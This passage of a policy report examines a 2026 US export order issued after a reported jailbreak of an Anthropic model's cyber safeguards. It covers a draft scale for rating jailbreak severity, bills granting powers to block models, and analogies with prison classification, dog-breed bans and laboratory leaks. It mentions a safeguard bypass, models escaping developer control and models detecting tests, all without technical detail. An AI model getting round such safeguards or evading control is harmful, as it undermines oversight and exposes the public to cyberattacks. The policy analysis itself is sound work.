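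The new safeguard classifier that Anthropic trained in response is harder to judge. The company's figure of over 99% measures how often the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report, so it gives little idea of how the classifier would handle a different one. Anthropic's admission that the classifier raises more false alarms is more credible, because admitting this hurts its business. Users complained about restricted coding and biology answers within days of the model's return, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

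Anthropic reports that government researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its view weakens the case for the order. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's judgement, and a general opinion of the safeguards would not show how serious this particular bypass was.

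The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, and that exporting them no longer required a licence. In export control, diversion means a product reaches someone who was not supposed to have it.

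Lutnick didn't specify what had reduced the risk, and Fox Business noted that it was not immediately clear what had changed the government's mind. Anthropic had added the classifier and promised to give officials earlier access to its models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing for joint research. Another developer in the same position would have to guess which of these the government had required.

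### One bypass and an order covering two models

One behaviour of one product triggered the June order, but the order restricted a whole model in both its versions.

| | What the Amazon report concerned | What the order restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Fable 5 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Behaviour | Finding software flaws, and one demonstration of an exploit | Every use, including essays and spreadsheets |
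| People | Anyone who knew the technique | All foreign nationals, and in practice everyone |

The restriction on Mythos 5 is the hardest part to justify from the report. Mythos 5 lacked the safeguards that the technique got around, and Anthropic had given it only to chosen partners, so the discovery revealed nothing new about what those partners could do with it. Restricting both models makes sense only if the government was worried about the capability they share, but that capability was just as great on 9 June. Officials then let Mythos 5, the less protected model, return first, presumably because they knew who would be using it.

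Nationality was also a poor proxy for the danger. The technique would have worked just as well for an American criminal, and the order cut off foreign hospitals and banks that were using the models to find security flaws in their own systems.

The government could reply that it had to act before it knew how far the problem went. Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated the public from Mythos-level hacking ability, and a technique that bypasses them in one case may bypass them in others. On the first day, nobody could be sure that the bypass was as minor as Anthropic claimed. This is a good argument for a broad restriction for a few days while testers find out what else the technique unlocks, but a weaker one for keeping the restriction after they know. Anthropic's post doesn't give the date CAISI finished its tests.

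### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic drew the lesson that neither developers nor governments had an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale that rates each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
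- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique scores low on capability gain. It probably also scores low on breadth, since it worked on several flaws but only for one kind of task. The other two scores depend on prompt details that Anthropic's post leaves out. A regulator using this scale would probably have asked for a fix to the safeguard and left Mythos 5 alone.

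The draft doesn't yet specify how to combine the scores, and different methods can rank the same jailbreaks differently. Suppose each of the four criteria is scored from 1 to 5. One jailbreak scores 5 on capability gain and 1 on everything else, and another scores 2 on all four. Both average 2. Multiplying the scores makes the second look worse, by 16 to 5, while counting only the highest score makes the first look worse, by 5 to 2. A regulator worried about catastrophe would probably want a very large capability gain to count even when the technique is obscure, because obscure techniques can be published overnight.

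The companies that would be judged by the scale are also writing it, so they have a reason to set a high threshold for calling a jailbreak "severe". In Anthropic's example of the most severe class, someone is already using the jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks. The company would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed such a case, but a government would want to act earlier.

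### When a restriction stops helping

A review should weigh a model's marginal capability, which is the help it adds to what other available tools provide, because a restriction prevents harm only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Marginal capability shrinks as other models improve. Once someone publishes an open-weight model that is just as good at hacking, the restriction no longer keeps that ability from attackers, although it still keeps the restricted model from defenders. An equally good commercial model would matter less, because its developer could still restrict it.

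Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones therefore give a rough expiry date for a restriction. Epoch AI has put the lag at about four months, and AISI at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so if these estimates hold, a comparable open-weight model should appear between early August and early November.

Anthropic's own forecast was slower. In June it predicted that many other companies would get there in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Both forecasts could be right, since one open-weight developer might get there well before most companies do. But the lag could be longer for a model like Mythos Preview, because open-weight developers can learn less from a model they can't use, and an average lag across many tasks may hide a longer one on the hardest tasks.

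Kimi K2.7's success with the Amazon examples is poor evidence that open-weight models had caught up, because even Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in 3 of 10 attempts, would be a much better test. An open-weight model with the same 30% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time. If it failed all ten, that would be good evidence that it was still behind, provided the testers had given it equally good tools and as much computing.

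The time between reviews determines how long a restriction stays in place after it stops being useful. If a restriction prevents 10 units of harm a month until an equivalent open-weight model appears, and harms honest users by 4 units a month until someone lifts it, then it does a net harm of 4 units for each month it remains after that model appears.

| Time between reviews | Net benefit if the lag is 4 months | Net benefit if the lag is 7 months |
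|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 34 |
| 12 months | −8 | 22 |
| 24 months | −56 | −26 |

For example, with a four-month lag and quarterly reviews, the restriction prevents 40 units of harm and causes 24 units of loss before it ends at the six-month review. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the burden of the reviews. It also assumes that reviewers notice immediately when an open-weight model has caught up.

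Stelling and colleagues warned that comparisons with competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards, and relying on marginal capability could do the same. The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, partly guards against this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people could get it from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't excuse a recipe for a weapon by pointing out that a rival's model provides it too. But the same definition covers help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that anything an open-weight model offers is publicly available.

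One solution is to use different baselines for different decisions. A model's class can depend on a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 that OpenAI uses for its High class in biology, so that competitors' releases don't change the model's class. The decision to widen access can depend on the model's marginal capability over models that nobody can withdraw. When a restriction expires on this ground, the danger may be as great as ever, but the restriction no longer reduces it, and the effort would be better spent on fixing software.

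### Powers to block a model in the bills of late 2026

By December 2026 Congress had several proposals that would replace improvised orders like the one in June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them, the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated another draft, and Senate negotiators have discussed a further one.

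| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The government, by withholding approval | An advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a serious and immediate danger |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
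| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | The model is judged unsafe |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would set up a full licensing system. Schiff had argued in October that profit and competition make voluntary safeguards hard to sustain, because a company that takes its time falls behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Licensing addresses this by making every company wait. It also reverses the burden of proof, since the government can keep a model off the market without showing that it is dangerous.

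The obvious objection is that a slow regulator restricts models simply by delaying them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology commented on an earlier blueprint and warned that a government gate is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. It counted roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted a model every two months and a review took a team 30 days, the regulator would need three teams working all year. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises the separate concern that large companies could capture the process and leave only a few models able to pass.

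The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external use, so it would cover unreleased models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under the draft, CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues regard the bill as the strongest of the three and think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. However, limiting the growth of capabilities would require measuring them, and the tests already saturate or miss abilities.

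Their main objection to the bill is timing. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the lag estimates hold, that is at least twice as long as open-weight models would need to match today's best models. In the meantime, officials could stop a model without the standards and embedded testers meant to inform that decision. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promised due process and described the emergency power as targeted. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text.

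The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Instead, licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the July version would let the secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supported the bill but wanted the government to have tools it could use before a catastrophe is imminent.

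The July text may give the secretary more discretion than Fathom feared. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above a certain size. Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the catastrophe itself is not close. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year might already qualify. A company would surely argue in court that "imminent" means more than this, so Congress would do better to settle the point in the definition.

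The size threshold also leaves a gap, because a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that enabled a hundred separate attacks, each causing $50 million in damage, would contribute to $5 billion in damage without meeting the threshold.

Under the bill, an under secretary would review the compute threshold of 10^26 operations at least every two years and decide whether to raise it. The July text does not let the under secretary lower it, even though better training methods will let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version adds audits of AI systems that help build other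 AI systems.

Anthropic's draft uses similar harm levels but makes the power much harder to use. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An independent evaluator who found one would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so an evaluator could have met this deadline after it was over.

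Critics point out that the harm levels are high and that Anthropic, which the law would regulate, wrote them. The June order strengthens the second criticism, because one reported bypass that several weaker models could match would hardly have met Anthropic's standard. The order formally applied only to foreign nationals, though, and a court might have to decide whether an export control counts as a suspension when the company can obey it only by switching the model off. Anthropic's best argument is that a judge would have demanded the detailed evidence that the company says it never received.

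The proposals also differ in whether a federal decision would be final. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws, so a state with its own blocking power could keep a model off its market even after the federal government had cleared it. Anthropic's draft and the Senate draft would override some state laws. Overriding them would spare developers repeated reviews, but no state could correct a federal reviewer's mistake.

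None of these powers is close to becoming law. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. To override a veto with every member voting, they would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 more senators.

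### Blocking first or going to court first

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before a model stopped running. Stan (2026) reports in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that Senate negotiators were considering the opposite order, in which the government blocks a release and the company can then challenge the decision in federal court. The order affects who bears the burden of delay while the court decides.

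Let *r* be the probability that the threat is real, *h* the harm a dangerous model does each day, and *b* the benefit that a safe one provides each day. If the court takes *T* days, blocking first has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*bT*, and waiting for the court has an expected cost of *rhT*. Blocking first is therefore better when:

*r* > *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If a real threat would do fifty times as much harm each day as a safe model does good, the government should block first whenever *r* is above about 2%. The length of the case cancels out, so a slow court doesn't change this threshold, but it increases the harm from either mistake. A false alarm that lasts 18 days, like the June controls if Anthropic is right about them, does six times as much harm as one that lasts three.

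The probability also changes as evidence comes in. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a newly reported bypass is serious, so they block the model. Testers then find that weaker models can do everything the bypass revealed. If testers would find this for 95% of minor bypasses but only 10% of serious ones, the chance that the bypass is serious falls to about 1.2%, and the government should lift the restriction.

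This is an argument for letting officials impose a restriction on their own for a few days, after which it would lapse unless they justified it to a judge. Officials could still stop a real attack immediately, and a developer could get a hearing while the evidence was fresh. Officials would also have to write down their reasons, so the next developer would know what it has to fix.

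## What prisons and dog-breed laws show about classifying by group

A restriction can last for decades if officials never have to justify it to anyone else. California kept hundreds of prisoners in isolation for more than ten years because it had classed them as gang members or associates. It later agreed to isolate people only for proven misconduct. Some dog laws likewise restrict whole breeds, while others restrict individual dogs that have attacked someone. Both prison classes and breed bans have existed long enough for researchers to measure some of their effects.

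### How California validated gang members

California's isolation units are called Security Housing Units (SHUs). In a lawsuit, people held in the SHU at Pelican Bay State Prison described spending at least 22 and a half hours a day in windowless concrete cells, without phone calls. The plaintiffs' *Summary of Ashker v. Governor of California Settlement Terms* (2015) reports that more than 500 people had been held there for over ten years, 78 of them for over twenty.

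Many prisoners in the Security Housing Unit (SHU) were there because of "gang validation", an official finding that a prisoner belonged to a prison gang or associated with one. A prison investigator gathered evidence, such as informants' statements, tattoos, drawings, or a list of names from another prisoner's cell. The Office of Correctional Safety then decided whether to validate the prisoner. If it did, he went to the SHU for an indefinite term, even if he had never broken a prison rule.

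The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Extending the Settlement Agreement* (2021) describes how hard it was to correct a mistaken validation. The office made its decision without hearing from the prisoner, and nobody outside the office could overturn it. Every six years, officials reviewed whether he was still active in the gang. Owning a photograph of a gang affiliate could count as activity, but the state had not told prisoners this. A single such item could keep him in isolation for another six years.

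Prisoners could also get out of isolation by "debriefing", which meant renouncing the gang and telling officials its secrets. A real member who debriefed risked retaliation against himself and his family. Prisoners whom the state had validated by mistake had the best claim to release, but they couldn't debrief because they had no secrets to tell. If reviewers mistook something innocent for gang activity in 70% of these prisoners' reviews, about half of them would still be in isolation after two reviews, or twelve years.

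### The move to proven conduct

Todd Ashker and Danny Troxell, who had each spent over two decades in the Pelican Bay SHU, sued in 2009 without a lawyer. Their case later became a class action, and prisoners held hunger strikes in 2011 and 2013. In 2015 the state settled and agreed to send validated prisoners to the SHU only if a hearing found them guilty of a serious offence, such as assault or possessing a weapon. The same offences could send any other prisoner there, and each term would have a fixed length.

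The state also agreed to review, within a year, everyone held in a SHU because of gang validation, and to release most of those who had not committed a serious offence in the previous two years. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented the prisoners, reports in *Court Finds Continued Systemic Constitutional Violations in California Prisons* that nearly 1,600 people left the SHUs under the agreement. KQED's *A Year After Settlement, Hundreds of State Prison Isolation Cells Empty* reports that the SHUs held more than 3,000 people at the time of the hunger strikes and that the state had begun to reduce that number before it settled, so the settlement doesn't explain the whole decline.

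Gang membership still mattered after 2015, but only once a prisoner had committed an offence. If the offence was connected to a gang, a validated prisoner had to complete a two-year programme after his SHU term before he could return to the general population. OpenAI does roughly the reverse. A model's class triggers minimum safeguards, and bad conduct can add to them. The difference makes sense if an AI system's first harmful act could do far more damage than a prisoner's first offence.

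### What the conduct rule left unresolved

A conduct rule needs reliable evidence of conduct. In California, some of that evidence came from confidential informants, and the accused prisoner saw only a summary of what they had said. In one case, an informant thought there was "a possibility" that four prisoners would order a murder, but the summary given to the prisoners described the murder as "almost certain".

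In April 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that such inaccuracies were systemic. It also found that hearing officers had often relied on informants without checking the informants' reliability. The court extended its oversight of the settlement by a year, and later by another year.

In *Ashker v. Newsom* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the first extension and vacated the second. The judges held that the summaries gave prisoners enough notice to prepare a defence, and that the prisoners had not shown that findings of guilt systematically lacked "some evidence", a low standard. They also held that the settlement did not allow an extension on the basis of the complaint about informants. The decision ended the oversight without establishing that the summaries were accurate, since a summary can exaggerate and still meet the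 constitutional minimum.

The state kept the old validations on file after the rule that relied on them ended, and the parole board continued to consider them. A policy adopted in 2017 barred prisoners from one kind of early parole hearing if the state had put them in a SHU for gang involvement in the previous five years. The district court had concluded that the old validations were unreliable and that the parole board seemed unaware of this. The Ninth Circuit took no position on their reliability. It held that prisoners had received what the Constitution requires in parole cases, which is a chance to be heard and a statement of reasons.

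AI classifications could persist in the same way. An insurer or a foreign regulator might keep relying on the class a developer first gave a model, even after the developer had corrected it. Whoever changes a classification should therefore notify everyone known to be using it.

### A trial of two scoring systems

Isolation is an extreme case. Most prisoners in California go to one of four security levels, and a score determines the level for about three quarters of them. The score depends on facts such as age, sentence length and previous time in custody. In the 1990s, statisticians at UCLA helped the state revise this system, partly by giving more weight to age and adding gang activity.

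Starting in November 1998, California tested the revision by randomly assigning more than 20,000 new prisoners to the old scoring system or the new one and following each of them for two years (Berk, 2004, *Conducting a Randomized Field Experiment for the California Department of Corrections*).

The new scores predicted misconduct better. Under the new system, a prisoner who scored 20 points higher than another had 5.6 times the odds of misconduct, compared with 3.2 times under the old one. The new system also put more people in Level III, the second strictest level, and fewer in Level I, the least strict.

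| Security level | Share of prisoners, old system | Share of prisoners, new system | Misconduct rate, old system | Misconduct rate, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 34% | 26% | 34% | 29% |
| Level II | 30% | 32% | 33% | 30% |
| Level III | 13% | 21% | 48% | 53% |
| Level IV | 5% | 4% | 52% | 50% |

Misconduct fell in Level I and rose in Level III because difficult prisoners had moved from one to the other. The overall rate, weighted by each level's share of prisoners, was about 37% under both systems. Better classification therefore changed where misconduct happened without noticeably reducing it. An AI scheme could have the same problem if testers classify models accurately but the restrictions on the higher classes have little effect.

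The table also shows why comparing classes directly can be misleading. When Berk adjusted for prisoners' scores, the odds of misconduct were far lower in Level IV than in Level I, so the strictest prisons seemed to suppress misconduct among the people most prone to it. Without that adjustment, Level IV prisons might appear to make people worse, because prisoners there misbehaved more often than those in Level I.

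Later evidence casts doubt on this last finding. Tahamont (2019), in *The Effect of Facility Security Classification on Serious Rules Violation Reports*, used the records of about 60,000 California prisoners to compare those just above and just below the cut-off scores. She found no effect of Level IV on reported misconduct. Prisoners in Level II were about 11 percentage points more likely to receive a report than similar prisoners in Level III, mostly for minor offences such as gambling.

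California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2019) recommended that independent researchers develop a new way to assign prisoners to security levels. It was concerned that existing policies might put some people in needlessly restrictive housing.

### How a harsher class can change behaviour

The California trial also let researchers compare similar prisoners held at very different security levels. Camp and Gaes studied 561 men who scored as Level I under the old system but Level III under the new one, so chance determined where they went. Tahamont reports that about 60% of them committed some kind of misconduct within two years, whichever level they were in. Those in Level I were no more likely to commit serious misconduct than those in Level III.

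*Unintended Consequences* (Gaes and Camp, 2009) reported that the men in Level III prisons were more likely to return to prison after release than similar men in Level I. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the stricter placement caused the difference. It is weaker evidence about other prisoners, since the two scoring systems very rarely place the same person two levels apart.

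Chen and Shapiro (2006), in *Does Prison Harden Inmates?*, looked for a similar effect in federal prisons. People who scored 6 usually went to minimum security, and those who scored 7 usually went to low security, the next level up. The two groups should have been much alike, so a jump in rearrests between them would suggest that the prisons caused it. In a sample of 948 people released in 1987, the three-year rearrest rate roughly doubled at the cut-off.

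The published version, *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (2007), was more cautious. In a passage quoted by the news site WhoWhatWhy, it described the estimates as "not uniformly statistically significant" because the samples were small. It still found no evidence that harsher conditions reduced reoffending.

A stricter prison could make people more likely to reoffend in several ways. It surrounds them with people who have longer and more violent records, and they may learn skills or make criminal contacts from them. It exposes them to more violence. It also weakens their ties to family and work. In a national survey that Chen and Shapiro cite, 14% of people in minimum security had been allowed temporary leave, compared with 2.5% in low security.

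These effects can make a bad classification look accurate. Suppose two groups of prisoners would each reoffend at a rate of 40%, but officials mistakenly put one group in a higher class, where harsher conditions raise its rate to 50%. An official who compares the groups will conclude that the higher class contains riskier people, even though the placement caused the whole difference.

### Identifying a breed by sight

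Breed laws depend on someone recognising the breed. Olson, Levy and colleagues tested this at four animal shelters in a study titled *Inconsistent Identification of Pit Bull-Type Dogs by Shelter Staff* (2015). At each shelter, four staff members recorded the likely breed of 30 dogs, 120 in all, and a laboratory then analysed the dogs' DNA.

Staff collectively identified 62 dogs as pit bull types, while the DNA tests identified 25. Individual staff members recognised between 33% and 75% of those 25 dogs and correctly ruled out between 52% and 100% of the others. A staff member who recognised 75% of the 25 and ruled out 80% of the other 95 would label about 38 dogs as pit bull types, and about half of those labels would be wrong.

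Some laws, however, define a banned type by its appearance, so a DNA test cannot show whether they cover a particular dog. These laws are easier to apply because they do not require a laboratory, but a dog's appearance predicts danger even less well than its breed does.

Testers of AI models also start from crude proxies such as training compute, but they can usually follow up with a better test, whereas a shelter worker can't tell whether a dog will bite by looking more closely at its head.

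### Whether breed bans reduce bites

Two careful evaluations of dog-breed laws reached different conclusions. In 2010 Denmark banned 13 breeds. People who already owned one of these dogs could generally keep it if they used a lead and muzzle in public. *The Effect of Breed-Specific Dog Legislation on Hospital Treated Dog Bites in Odense, Denmark* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) compared the number of dog-bite patients at one hospital's emergency department before and after the law took effect. It found no clear effect from either the ban or the lead and muzzle rules.

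Raghavan, Martens and colleagues (2013) found some benefit in the Canadian province of Manitoba, where 16 local areas had banned pit bull types. Their study, *Effectiveness of Breed-Specific Legislation in Decreasing the Incidence of Dog-Bite Injury Hospitalisations*, covered 1984 to 2006. Hospital admissions for dog bites were 3.47 per 100,000 people a year without a ban and 2.84 with one, about 18% lower.

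The change across the province could partly reflect a general decline in bites over time, so the researchers also compared Winnipeg, which had a ban, with Brandon, which did not. Winnipeg's rate was 29% higher than Brandon's before the ban and 10% higher afterwards. Among people under 20, it went from 28% higher to 8% lower. This is stronger evidence than the province-wide change, but it depends on a single comparison city, and something else may have changed in either place.

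Both studies could be right, because the Danish study counted everyone who came to the emergency department, while the Canadian one counted only people admitted to hospital for their injuries. A ban on powerful dogs might prevent some severe injuries while hardly changing the total number of bites. If a hospital treats 200 bites a year, the banned breeds cause 5% of them, and a ban halves that number, the hospital would treat five fewer bites a year. But the total would typically vary by about 14 from year to year through chance alone.

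An evaluation of an AI restriction should therefore measure the harm the restriction is supposed to prevent. A rule meant to prevent attacks on power grids might work well without affecting the total number of cyberattacks, most of which don't require a model in the highest class.

### Britain's XL Bully ban

The UK has restricted dogs by type since the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which banned pit bull terriers and three other types. In *Does the Dangerous Dogs Act Protect Against Animal Attacks?*, Klaassen, Buckley and Esmail (1996) compared the bites treated at one emergency department before the act and two years after it. They concluded that the act had done little to protect the public.

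After a series of fatal attacks, the government added the XL Bully to the list of banned dogs. In England and Wales, breeding and selling the dogs became illegal on 31 December 2023, and keeping one without a certificate of exemption became illegal on 1 February 2024. The official definition relies on appearance. An adult male must be at least 20 inches tall at the shoulder and have a number of other features, such as a heavy, broad head. Owners registered more than 50,000 dogs for exemption. They had to neuter and insure the dogs, and keep them muzzled and on a lead in public.

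The muzzle rule for XL Bullies does not apply inside the owner's home. In May 2024, two registered XL Bullies killed their owner at her home in east London. A similar gap exists when a developer restricts an AI model's release but not its internal use.

Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether the XL Bully ban works. Suppose dogs kill ten people a year, XL Bullies cause half of those deaths, and the ban prevents half of the deaths they cause. The expected number would fall to 7.5, but the chance of ten or more deaths the next year would still be 22%. Hospital admissions for severe bites would give better evidence, especially if researchers could compare areas where police enforce the ban more and less strictly.

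### How far the comparison with AI goes

Prisons, breed laws and capability-based AI restrictions all use group membership to predict whether individuals will cause harm. In all three, officials can draw the group's boundary badly or misclassify individuals. But testers can study an AI model in ways that nobody can study a prisoner or a dog.

Unlike prisons, AI testers can repeat a test from the same starting point. California needed thousands of prisoners and two years to compare its scoring systems, because each man could experience only one placement. An AI tester can run the same model a thousand times each with and without a restriction. Anthropic relied on this when it reran its models' break-ins, although a model may still detect that it is being tested.

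Copies of a model are nearly identical, so if one can break into a hardened browser, every other copy can too, given the same tools and enough attempts. But if one pit bull attacks a child, we learn little about the pit bull next door. Restricting every copy because of what one can do therefore avoids the faulty generalisation made about dogs. The copies may still behave differently, because different users give them different instructions.

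The disadvantage is that a mistake affects every copy. If officials have a 5% chance of misclassifying each of 1,000 prisoners, and their errors are independent, they will misclassify about 50. If testers have the same chance of misclassifying a model with 1,000 copies, they will either classify every copy correctly or misclassify all 1,000.

Capability is also more directly related to harm than breed or gang affiliation is. The ability to write a working exploit is part of what an attacker needs, whereas a photograph of a gang member does not help a prisoner attack anyone. The relationship is less direct when a test measures only knowledge, as the multiple-choice biology tests do.

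The prison studies' findings on the effects of placement apply least well to AI. Putting a model in a higher class does not change its weights, so the restriction alone can't harden it. But restricting access can lead a developer to change the model. For example, vetting customers made it more reasonable for OpenAI to build GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests.

### The objection to restricting people for their status

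The prisoners in Ashker also objected on moral grounds that the state was isolating them for who they were or whom they knew, regardless of what they did. They argued that they were entitled to know how they could change their behaviour to get out. The US Supreme Court applied a related principle in *Robinson v. California* (1962), when it struck down a state law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics, because the law punished a condition and not an act.

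A prisoner in a windowless cell suffers in the same way whether the state calls his isolation a punishment or a security measure. California could defend validation as a security measure, and courts had upheld validations that followed certain minimum procedures. But the longer the isolation lasts, the harder it is to justify by a prediction that the prisoner has no real chance to disprove.

Breed bans raise a milder form of the objection for owners, who may have to muzzle or give up a dog that has never hurt anyone. AI rules raise the objection when they classify people. The June 2026 export order, for example, restricted people by nationality, and nobody could regain access by behaving well or passing a security check. Companies that apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access are better off because they can work towards the published requirements.

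## What laboratories, hospitals and quarantine show about leaks

Laboratories and hospitals also isolate by category. A laboratory contains a virus because of what it can do, and a hospital gives a patient her own room because of what she carries, even if nobody has caught it from her. When the isolation fails, people or animals fall ill, so investigators have examined some of these leaks closely.

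### How biosafety levels work

Biosafety levels, the loose model for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, run from 1 to 4. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for moderately dangerous agents, such as salmonella. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as tuberculosis, and Level 4 is for the deadliest, such as Ebola. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below. A Level 3 laboratory, for example, draws air inwards so that germs don't drift out when someone opens a door.

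Safety staff assess the microbe and the procedure together, so the same microbe can require different biosafety levels. A hospital laboratory can usually test a patient's sample for anthrax at Level 2, but growing large amounts of the bacterium, or any work that might release its spores into the air, requires Level 3. An AI developer makes a similar judgement when it rates a model together with its tools.

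Britain has separate categories for animal diseases, based on the threat to livestock. Foot-and-mouth virus hardly ever harms people, but it is in the strictest one, Category 4.

### The shared drains at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease at a farm in Surrey, a few kilometres from the Pirbright laboratories, according to The Dairy Site's *Initial Report On Potential Biosecurity Breaches At Pirbright*. Two organisations there handled the live virus, the Institute for Animal Health for research and a company called Merial to make vaccines. The government asked a group of scientists to find out whether the virus had escaped from either of them. Spratt (2007), who chaired the group, reported "very little doubt" that it had in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*.

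Both organisations worked at Category 4, but on very different scales. Most of the institute's experiments used small amounts of virus inside safety cabinets, while Merial grew it in batches of 6,000 litres. Inspectors found no defects in the air filters or the other main safety features of either laboratory. The group was more worried about the waste water. Each organisation disinfected its waste water and sent it down a separate pipe. The pipes joined and led to a treatment plant run by the institute, where caustic soda was supposed to kill any remaining virus.

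The group doubted that disinfection could cope with Merial's volumes. Suppose it kills all but one virus particle in a million. A laboratory that throws away ten million particles would release ten, and a factory that throws away a thousand trillion would release a billion. Both were in the same category because it depended on the virus, but the factory needed a much better barrier.

Government inspectors knew that live virus might enter the drains, so they counted them as part of the Category 4 containment. But the drains were old, nobody seems to have inspected them thoroughly and regularly, and they very probably leaked.

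Responsibility for the drains was divided. Merial's site director agreed that its waste probably contained live virus, but the safety officer at the institute, which ran the treatment plant, apparently didn't know this. The institute, Merial and the environment department (Defra) had discussed replacing the pipes for several years, but nobody had provided the money. Defra licensed and inspected the laboratories and also paid for about 65% of the institute's work at Pirbright, so strict enforcement could have disrupted research it was funding.

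Spratt thought that virus from Merial had most likely leaked from the drains and contaminated the ground, and that vehicles had then carried it to the farm. Contractors had been working above the defective pipes. But no experiment confirmed this explanation, and the genetic evidence couldn't show which organisation was the source. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five genetic positions and from the institute's at six.

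The group recommended allowing work with live virus only if the waste was completely inactivated before it entered the pipes. This would make the organisation that produced the waste responsible for making it safe, and a cracked pipe would matter less. The group also wanted the two safety officers to meet regularly, and suggested an independent regulator.

### Anthrax extracts at the CDC

The leak at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began with a mistake about whether some material was still dangerous. On 5 June 2014, a scientist working under Level 3 conditions in one of its bioterrorism laboratories prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes anthrax. The extracts were for testing a machine that identifies bacteria quickly, according to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*. The chemicals used to make them were supposed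 to kill the bacteria.

To check, the scientist took a sample after ten minutes of treatment and tried to grow bacteria from it. A day later nothing had grown, and the extracts went to a Level 2 area. According to the CDC timeline, staff prepared material from them on 6 and 12 June and sent it to two other Level 2 laboratories. In one of these, someone used nitrogen to blow flakes off a plate, which could have put spores into the air. On 13 June, a week after the extracts left Level 3, somebody noticed bacteria growing in the ten-minute sample. MLO's *CDC lab determines possible anthrax exposures; staff provided antibiotics/monitoring* (2014) reported the agency's early count of about 75 staff who might have been exposed.

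People had misclassified the material and carried it out themselves, without any barrier breaking. They did not have to carry it far, because the laboratory had both Level 3 and Level 2 areas, as the CDC told Congress.

The bacterial growth proved that ten minutes of treatment had not been enough. It was weaker evidence that the other laboratories had received live anthrax, because the extracts they were sent had apparently spent much longer in the chemicals. The agency described the anthrax as "potentially viable".

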